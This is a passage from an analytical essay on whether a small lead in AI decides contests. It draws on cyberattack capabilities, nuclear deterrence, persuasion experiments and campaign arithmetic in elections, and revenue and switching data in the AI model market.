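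Outside testers also disagreed about the size of the lead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, by mid-May, outside tests suggested a specialised version of GPT-5.5 was just as powerful. Epoch AI attributes similar claims to comparisons that used either an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Even by Epoch AI's account, a close competitor was only months behind.

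A lead of a few months in AI could be enough for an attacker, because the flaws it finds can remain open after the lead is gone. Suppose a government uses its better model to find 100 exploitable flaws in a rival's networks, and the rival fixes a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After seven months, when the rival may have an equally good model, about 21 flaws are still open, and the government could have kept them for a crisis. Giving defenders early access to new models reduces this advantage by speeding up repairs.

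Finding a way into a system is only part of an operation. Early users told Axios that people had to direct the models and check their results, which suggests that skill matters in hacking as it did in Biddle's tank battles. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs a software security firm, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm went beyond the evidence about its use in practice.

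A successful attack may also bring no lasting advantage. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military used. Starlink terminals began arriving within days, and Kyiv did not fall. There is no public evidence that Mythos Preview has changed the result of any conflict. But Anthropic chose to give it to defenders, so its release is a poor test of what an aggressive government could do with the same lead.

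### What nuclear weapons put out of reach

Even an army that could win every battle would have little hope of conquering a country with secure nuclear forces. Such forces can survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so the attacker would lose its own cities. The largest nuclear powers protect some of their weapons by hiding them in submarines or moving them on trucks.

*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, argued that the threat of nuclear retaliation limits what the winner of an AI race could impose on its rivals. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the system that controls them, or stop every missile that survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubted that AI would make any of these reliable soon. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to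 do so.

An attacker needs to be nearly perfect to destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 95 percent, five launchers survive on average, and the attacker destroys them all only 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it destroys them all 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent of the time. Most improvements in AI would therefore leave deterrence intact, but a small further advantage could matter a great deal once an attacker is close to perfect.

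AI could help find mobile launchers by searching satellite images much faster than people can, but a launcher can move before a missile reaches it. If the missile takes 30 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, unless the attacker can keep tracking it. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks light and most radio signals. AI may be able to pick out a faint sound from the noise of the ocean, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it.

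A country hiding its weapons can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help with deception, for example by making decoys more convincing. A better search program might then find more false targets. Daryl Press has long been less confident that hiding will keep working. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), he and Keir Lieber argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Small arsenals are the most vulnerable. Britain, for example, normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy would need to find only that one.

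Command systems may be the more serious weakness. The arithmetic above assumes that each launcher survives or fails separately, but an attack on communications could disable all 100 at once by stopping them from receiving orders. Governments have prepared for this. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which hackers cannot alter, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Other precautions are more dangerous. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces might let local commanders fire without further orders, or launch as soon as it receives a warning, which could turn a false alarm into a war.

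Nuclear weapons also deter much less when the stakes are lower. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack air bases that housed long-range bombers. Ukrainian officials said that some of the drones could use AI to continue if they lost their signal. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, including bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but it did not. The attack relied more on surprise than on AI and would be hard to repeat, but Russia lost aircraft that it could not easily replace.

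## Evidence from elections

Elections ought to be among the contests where a small advantage in AI matters most. The candidate with the most votes gets the whole office however narrow the lead, and some leads are tiny. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, with 2,912,790 to Al Gore's 2,912,253. In 2020 Mariannette Miller-Meeks won a seat in Congress from Iowa by six votes, with 196,964 to Rita Hart's 196,958.

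Such results are rare. In 2024 the winner's margin was below 0.3 percentage points in only three of the 435 races for the US House of Representatives. Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215, so they would have lost their majority if they had lost three more seats. Their three narrowest wins, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, were by about 7,300 votes in total, but the widest of those margins was 1 point. If every margin had shifted 0.3 points towards the Democrats, Republicans would have lost one more seat, and if the shift had been slightly more than 1 point, they would have lost the House.

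### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

Most of the evidence on AI and voters comes from survey experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for.

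When GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 argued with people in conversation, they were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written arguments also changed attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

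Opinions about policies are usually easier to change than choices between candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether talking with an AI model could change the latter. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

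The American result is probably the best guide to a hard-fought contest, since voters there had already heard a lot about both candidates. It also shows that equal access to a model doesn't always bring equal benefits. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have. If a model has more usable material for one candidate, that candidate gains more when both campaigns use it. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

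### AI against skilled people

A campaign deciding whether to use AI needs to know how AI compares with the people it would replace. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, based on 18,978 text conversations in which participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or a model. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

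| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Additional shift from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

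The explanation seems to be the number of factual claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wants votes in November would therefore do better to hold its conversations in October than in January. But waiting leaves less time to reach people, and in many places some of them will already have voted.

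### The prediction about persuasion

These results partly test the prediction about persuasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, a condition they stressed. They think tests in which people just report a belief, or give a small bonus to charity, are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something harmful.

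Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to most of what Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026. In their final experiment, an AI and 18 canvassers each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, so the AI's result was impressive, but giving away a few pence is hardly acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind teams of people using simple software, whereas the canvassers and debaters worked alone and could not paste in prepared text.

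The prediction, as worded, has not been disproved, but there is evidence against the reasoning behind it. A model was 50% more persuasive than world-champion debaters on subjects the debaters had picked, which could not have happened if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion.

Whether the narrow prediction is right hardly matters for elections. One vote almost never decides a result, so a voter loses almost nothing by voting for the wrong candidate, even if the wrong government later does them great harm. A campaign can also target people who barely prefer the other side rather than those with strong reasons to oppose it. AI could therefore be good at persuading voters even if it were useless at persuading people to hand over their savings.

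Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for calm was that the election manipulation many people feared from AI had not happened. In December 2024 they reviewed 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half were not deceptive, and people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This is good evidence that fake videos didn't transform the 2024 elections. It is weaker evidence about conversational persuasion, which few campaigns were then using and which leaves no video for journalists to find.

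### Whether a better model persuades more

The experiments so far compare AI with people or with nothing. To test the argument about small edges, experiments would have to compare a good model with a slightly worse one, because a campaign without access to the best model would use the next best.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that, across all their models, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Epoch AI has estimated that developers double their training computation roughly every six months. By this measure, if one campaign's model were six months behind the other's, the better model would be only about half a point more persuasive per conversation.

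Among the most advanced models they tested, size was not a useful guide at all.

| Model | Estimated training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Models sold at the same time can therefore differ enough in persuasiveness to matter, but a campaign could not rely on a general ranking of AI ability to choose between them.

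The researchers trained a separate model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but added only 0.6 points to the leading companies' models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which any campaign can do, made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could.

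An edge in persuasion therefore probably depends more on knowing how to use a fairly recent model than on having the newest one. It may also depend on data that is hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues declined to release most of their 2026 transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. A party that held tens of thousands of conversations early in a campaign, and surveyed people afterwards, could build such a dataset privately. Its opponent couldn't get the same advantage by subscribing to a better chatbot. On the other hand, if persuasion comes mostly from the volume of claims, every modern model already has most of what is needed to persuade people.

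### From opinions to votes

Field experiments give a much lower estimate of what campaigns can achieve. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

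Later work found small effects rather than none. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments and found that seeing one changed vote choice by less than a percentage point on average. The effect was similar whatever the message, the sender or the audience. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had larger effects than video advertisements typically do, so AI conversation may be an exception. But the earlier research is a reason to be cautious about applying survey results to elections. Broockman and Kalla themselves had found in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, yet the usual campaign contact didn't change votes.

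The AI experiments also avoided the hardest part of a campaign, getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers warn that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

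Reach and persuasion can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a campaign's AI holds conversations with 5 percent of voters, and 3 in every 100 of them switch to its candidate and stay switched until they vote. The candidate's share rises by 5 percent of 3 points, or 0.15 points. The opponent's share falls by the same amount, so the margin changes by 0.3. In general,

$$\Delta M = 2\,(r_A d_A - r_B d_B)$$

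where ΔM is the change in the margin in favour of campaign A, r is the fraction of voters that each campaign reaches, and d is the shift among them in percentage points.

| Situation | Campaign A | Campaign B | Change in margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the tool | 5 percent reached, 3-point shift | None | +0.30 |
| Only A has it, and two-thirds of the effect fades | 5 percent, 1 point | None | +0.10 |
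| B has a slightly worse tool | 5 percent, 3 points | 5 percent, 2.5 points | +0.05 |
| Both have the same tool | 5 percent, 3 points | 5 percent, 3 points | 0 |
| B has a slightly worse tool but reaches more people | 5 percent, 3 points | 10 percent, 2.5 points | −0.20 |

Even the 0.05 points from a slightly better tool would have been worth about 3,000 votes in Florida in 2000, where Bush won by 537. But so many other things were worth 537 votes, including a confusing ballot in a single county, that it would be odd to call any one of them the cause. Before an election, nobody knows which races will be that close. Suppose a race looks like a toss-up and forecasts of the margin are typically wrong by about 5 points. An extra 0.3 points then raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 52.4 percent, and an extra 0.05 points raises it to 50.4. An election is as winner-take-all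 as any contest, but the uncertainty about votes is so large that a small edge rarely changes who wins.

A party that fights many such races at once gains more from the same advantage. An extra 0.3 points in each of 40 toss-ups would win it about one more seat on average. Democrats would have needed a full point in the Pennsylvania district to flip the House in 2024. At 3 points per conversation, that means reaching about 17 percent of the district's voters, or nearly 70,000 conversations. The computing would be cheap, but it would be hard to find that many people who want to discuss politics with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

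A campaign without an equal chatbot could try to discredit its rival's instead of building its own. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Revealing that a machine wrote a message may not be enough, since such labels have not made messages less persuasive in earlier research.

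If both campaigns rent the same model, its developer may have more influence over the result than either campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. If a model argued slightly less well for one party, the other would gain an advantage, and it might take a large experiment to detect the difference.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

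The November 2026 US midterm elections were the first in which campaigns openly spent large sums on AI-made material. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that about 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Democrats then won both houses of Congress.

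Republicans had the advantage and lost, but this is a poor test of a one-sided advantage because nobody knows how they would have done without the ads. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so Democrats could have won whether the ads saved Republicans a few seats, lost them a few or made no difference. Republicans also spent more on Senate advertising in general, but few people would conclude that buying ads loses votes. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) puts ad spending for Republican Senate candidates at $267 million in the two weeks to October 11, against $196 million for Democrats.

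The AI-made ads also accounted for less than 3 percent of the cycle's total advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). Most of the $187 million went to showing the ads, and a television station charges the same to air AI video as it does to air actors. The spending total therefore doesn't measure how AI changes production costs or the kinds of scene a campaign can show.

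The count is uncertain. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes a list of AI-made ads that its researchers built from news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. They had found 33 ads by May and 164 by early September, and they call the list an undercount. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69 percent of the ads they found had none. A fabricated speech by an opponent is much easier to spot than a script that a chatbot drafted or a background that AI filled in. If Democrats preferred the less visible uses, the list would exaggerate the difference between the parties.

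Democrats and Republicans probably did differ in how they used AI, but by choice rather than because of unequal access. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' dislike of them would make the technology a liability. Democrats could have bought the same video software as Republicans at any time, so the midterms provide little evidence about what happens when one side has AI that the other can't get.

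The Democrats' bet may have been sensible. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that there is growing evidence that AI-made ads backfire, and notes that Andrew Cuomo was criticized for using them in the 2025 New York mayoral race, which he lost. A single defeat is weak evidence, for the same reason that the midterms are. To measure the effect properly, a campaign would have to randomly assign areas to see either an AI-made ad or a conventional one, and then compare the votes.

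### Targeting, turnout and district maps

The evidence that AI helps campaigns by tailoring messages to individuals is mixed and mostly disappointing, though many people expected this to be its main benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the cases where one side did better. In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.4 points on average and always less than 1. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

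Choosing whom to contact may be more valuable than choosing what to tell them. One of the rare successes in Kalla and Broockman's review involved a campaign that put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters. Campaigns already use statistical models for this, so AI would have to improve on a method that both parties know well. Testing ads can also help. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) studied 146 experiments in which campaigns tested their own ads. The theories they examined were of limited use in predicting which ads would work, so testing gave an advantage, mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the winning ad widely. AI that produces a hundred versions of an ad overnight would make testing more useful, and would probably favour the same well-funded campaigns.

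A campaign can also gain by getting more of its supporters to vote. This doesn't require changing anyone's mind, but each extra supporter who votes adds only one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches sides adds two. Some methods work well. In a Michigan primary in 2006, letters that listed whether people and their neighbours had voted in earlier elections raised turnout by 8 points. Digital methods have done less. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million online advertising programme against Trump that targeted 2 million voters during the 2020 presidential election. It had no detectable effect on average turnout, though it seemed to raise turnout among Biden-leaning voters by about 0.4 points and lower it among Trump-leaning voters by about 0.3.

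AI that is better at changing people's opinions may not be much better at getting them to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fact-heavy conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action.

The largest advantage computers have given a party probably came from drawing districts. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans used mapping software and past election results to redraw legislative districts. The next year they won 60 of the 99 assembly seats with 48.6 percent of the two-party vote. Part of that gap arose because Democrats cluster in cities, but the mapmakers had also compared draft maps by how many seats Republicans were likely to win under each. No persuasion experiment suggests that a chatbot could give a party a comparable advantage.

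Better AI might not add much to gerrymandering, because ordinary software was already good enough. Rivals can also copy the method. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map to gain up to five seats, and within months California voters approved a map meant to give Democrats about as many. Opponents can use the same computing power to challenge a map in court, by generating thousands of alternatives to show how unlikely the official one is. Software also doesn't give a party the legal authority to draw the lines, which in most states belongs to whoever won the last election. Wisconsin's Republicans had that authority in 2011, and they kept their advantage until the state's supreme court struck down the successor to their map in December 2023.

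## Evidence from markets for AI

A candidate who comes second in an election gets nothing, but a company that comes second in a market still makes money. Market share is zero-sum because all the shares add up to 100 percent, but revenue isn't, because the market can grow. If a market's total revenue grows from 100 to 300 while one firm's share falls from 50 to 30 percent, that firm's revenue still rises from 50 to 90. Neither share nor revenue measures what customers gain. If prices halve and customers buy 50 percent more, the industry's revenue falls by a quarter even though customers pay less and get more.

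Something like this happened to OpenAI in the year to September 2026. Its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Bloomberg. Over the same year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its planned stock market listing.

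| Quarter | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 73 percent |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37 percent |
| July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 37 percent |

The shares in the table cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, which count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own cut of some such sales. This difference probably doesn't explain the shift. If Anthropic's revenue were 30 percent lower in every quarter, OpenAI's share would still have fallen from about 80 to 46 percent.

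Customers gained too, because prices fell. Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models. According to Anthropic's filing, its price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters cost it about $600 million, which its customers saved.

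### Why a slight advantage can win a market

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in quality can produce huge differences in income. Top performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between the two (quoted by the Minneapolis Fed). Rosen's explanation, as Living Economics summarises it, is that a performer can reach a vast audience at little extra cost, for example through recordings, and that audiences don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one very good one.

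Suppose a million people each buy one of two pianists' recordings of the same sonata. Both recordings cost the same, and 90 percent of buyers think one pianist plays it slightly better. That pianist sells 900,000 copies and the other sells 100,000, however small the difference in their playing. A slightly better barber can't do the same, because nobody can cut 900,000 people's hair. In Tullock's contest formula, the market for recordings has a high m, if p is read as a share of customers instead of a chance of winning.

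Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argued that stars need not be more talented than their rivals. People enjoy music more when they know something about it and can discuss it with others, so they may choose whoever is already popular. Software such as a social network can have a similar network effect, so an early lead in such a market might matter more than a better product.

AI models meet Rosen's conditions only partly. A developer can copy a model cheaply, but every answer uses computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had sales of $16.3 billion, so each dollar of sales cost about 15 cents to serve (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Capacity can also run short. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its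 multi-year deals, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames the computing costs, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations was larger than the loss.

Customers also differ in how much they would pay for the best model. Suppose one model completes 90 percent of a company's tasks, another completes 85 percent, and the better one costs 10 cents more per task. For every hundred tasks, the better model prevents five failures and costs an extra $10, so it is worth buying only if a failure costs the company more than $2. A bug in a bank's payment software costs much more than that, but a clumsy summary of a customer's phone call probably doesn't.

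### How far customers moved between developers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and manages expenses, tracks what its American business customers pay for. Kharazian, who runs its economic research, reports that 56.8 percent of them paid for AI in October 2026, including 44.8 percent that paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent that paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent that paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. At least 28.6 percent of the customers, or half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can thus gain a customer without its rival losing one, although the two still compete for the customer's budget.

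Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that Ramp's index counts any payment in a month, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends millions. Ramp's customers also aren't typical American businesses. About a quarter of all US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. An AI developer can therefore take a large part of the market by making the preferred coding tool for a small number of companies, most of them in technology, finance and technical services. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) attributes Anthropic's hold on corporate customers to its coding tools. OpenAI's fall from 73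 to 37 percent looks like a superstar effect in one kind of work, coding, where businesses spend the most.

OpenAI then recovered some ground with new models, aggressive price cuts and more emphasis on agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 金融界 reported that OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and made up about half of its revenue, which means they rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use. If that proportion held in both quarters, OpenAI's share of the two companies' business sales rose from about 21 to 27 percent. Its overall share stayed level because its consumer revenue grew by only about a fifth.

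A change of six points in three months is fast, but it's far from winner-take-all. OpenAI improved its models and cut its prices at about the same time, so the change doesn't show how customers respond to quality alone. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) cites reporting that software engineers increasingly used OpenAI's models after the price cuts. There is also no single date when the lead in quality passed from one company to another, because the best model depends on the task.

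By October the movement had slowed. Ramp's customers spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's, but Anthropic gained paying businesses and OpenAI didn't. SpaceXAI grew fastest, with its share of businesses rising from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in one month.

Contracts would let many customers move much faster than this. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its sales in the previous three months. In practice, how easily customers switch depends on how they use a model. The economist Andrey Fradkin, in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can change models with very little work. New models there gained users quickly and levelled off within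 weeks. Some took most of their use from other models, while others mainly brought in new users.

Larger companies seem slower to switch suppliers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in 2025 that 11 percent of the technical leaders it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic and surveyed only about 150 people, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But a developer can fall behind for a few months and lose very few customers if most of them take longer to switch than the developer takes to catch up.

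The leading company doesn't seem to regard its position as safe. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own research, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Buyers who accept less than the best

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

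Airbnb and DoorDash could afford the best American models but decided that some jobs didn't need them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Airbnb preferred Qwen to American models because it saved money and ran faster. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

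Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Alibaba therefore has a share of Airbnb's AI use but gets no revenue from it, and payment data such as Ramp's can miss such use. Those data indicate that businesses still spend most of their AI money on the best models. The top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent in September. But spending understates how much businesses use cheaper models. If the other models cost a tenth as much per token, the remaining 30.5 percent of spending would buy about 81 percent of the tokens.

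The chairs chose three companies as illustrations, so their report can't show how common the practice is. It is still good evidence against the idea that a better model must take the whole market. It is weaker evidence about contests in which only the winner gets anything. A customer who gets an adequate answer has no reason to care that another model's would have been better, but a trading firm with an adequate model can lose every trade to a rival with a faster one.

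The chairs worry about dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks installed and that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's experience only partly supports this concern. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could easily switch away from most of the others. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if the developer cuts off contact. It would depend on the developer mainly for newer versions, and the chairs note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

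### Companies that use AI against their competitors

Most companies don't sell AI but may use it to win business from competitors. The best evidence on whether this works predates chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) used employees' résumés to measure American firms' investment in AI from 2010 to 2018. Firms with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers grew their sales by about 20 percent more over the period. This growth occurred mainly in firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

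The study gives some support to both explanations of that growth. Firms that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, which suggests that they offered customers something new. They didn't become clearly more productive, so they probably weren't just undercutting rivals with lower costs. But concentration rose, which means the largest firms also gained share. The study compares firms by their ties to universities that trained many AI specialists, which helps separate cause from effect, though firms with such ties may differ in other ways too.

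*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025), a study of tens of thousands of American manufacturers, found that firms that adopted AI tended to lose productivity in the short run, as they reorganised, but later to outgrow firms that hadn't adopted it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. It also means that a firm that starts early may gain market share from one that waits for proof that AI helps.

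AI can make competitors richer without either of them gaining market share. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied German petrol stations that began using software to set prices. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, profit margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted the software, and didn't rise if only one did. When both adopted it, they gained in absolute terms at drivers' expense, but neither gained relative to the other.

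There is much less evidence about how generative AI affects market share. In a randomised experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of them an AI adviser built on GPT-4. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to business results. It improved results by about 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well, but worsened them by about 8 percent for those who had been struggling. Access to the same tool therefore widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. The researchers didn't measure whether the stronger businesses took customers from the weaker ones.

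Surveys of large companies are mostly about savings. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, described in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40 percent reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10 percent. That is a modest absolute gain, but where firms keep 3 percent of sales as profit, a firm that cuts its costs by 5 percent when its rivals don't makes a large relative gain. It can keep the difference as profit or cut its prices and take their customers. If every firm makes the same saving, competition should pass most of it on to customers, much as the gains from AI might cancel out between well-matched lawyers.

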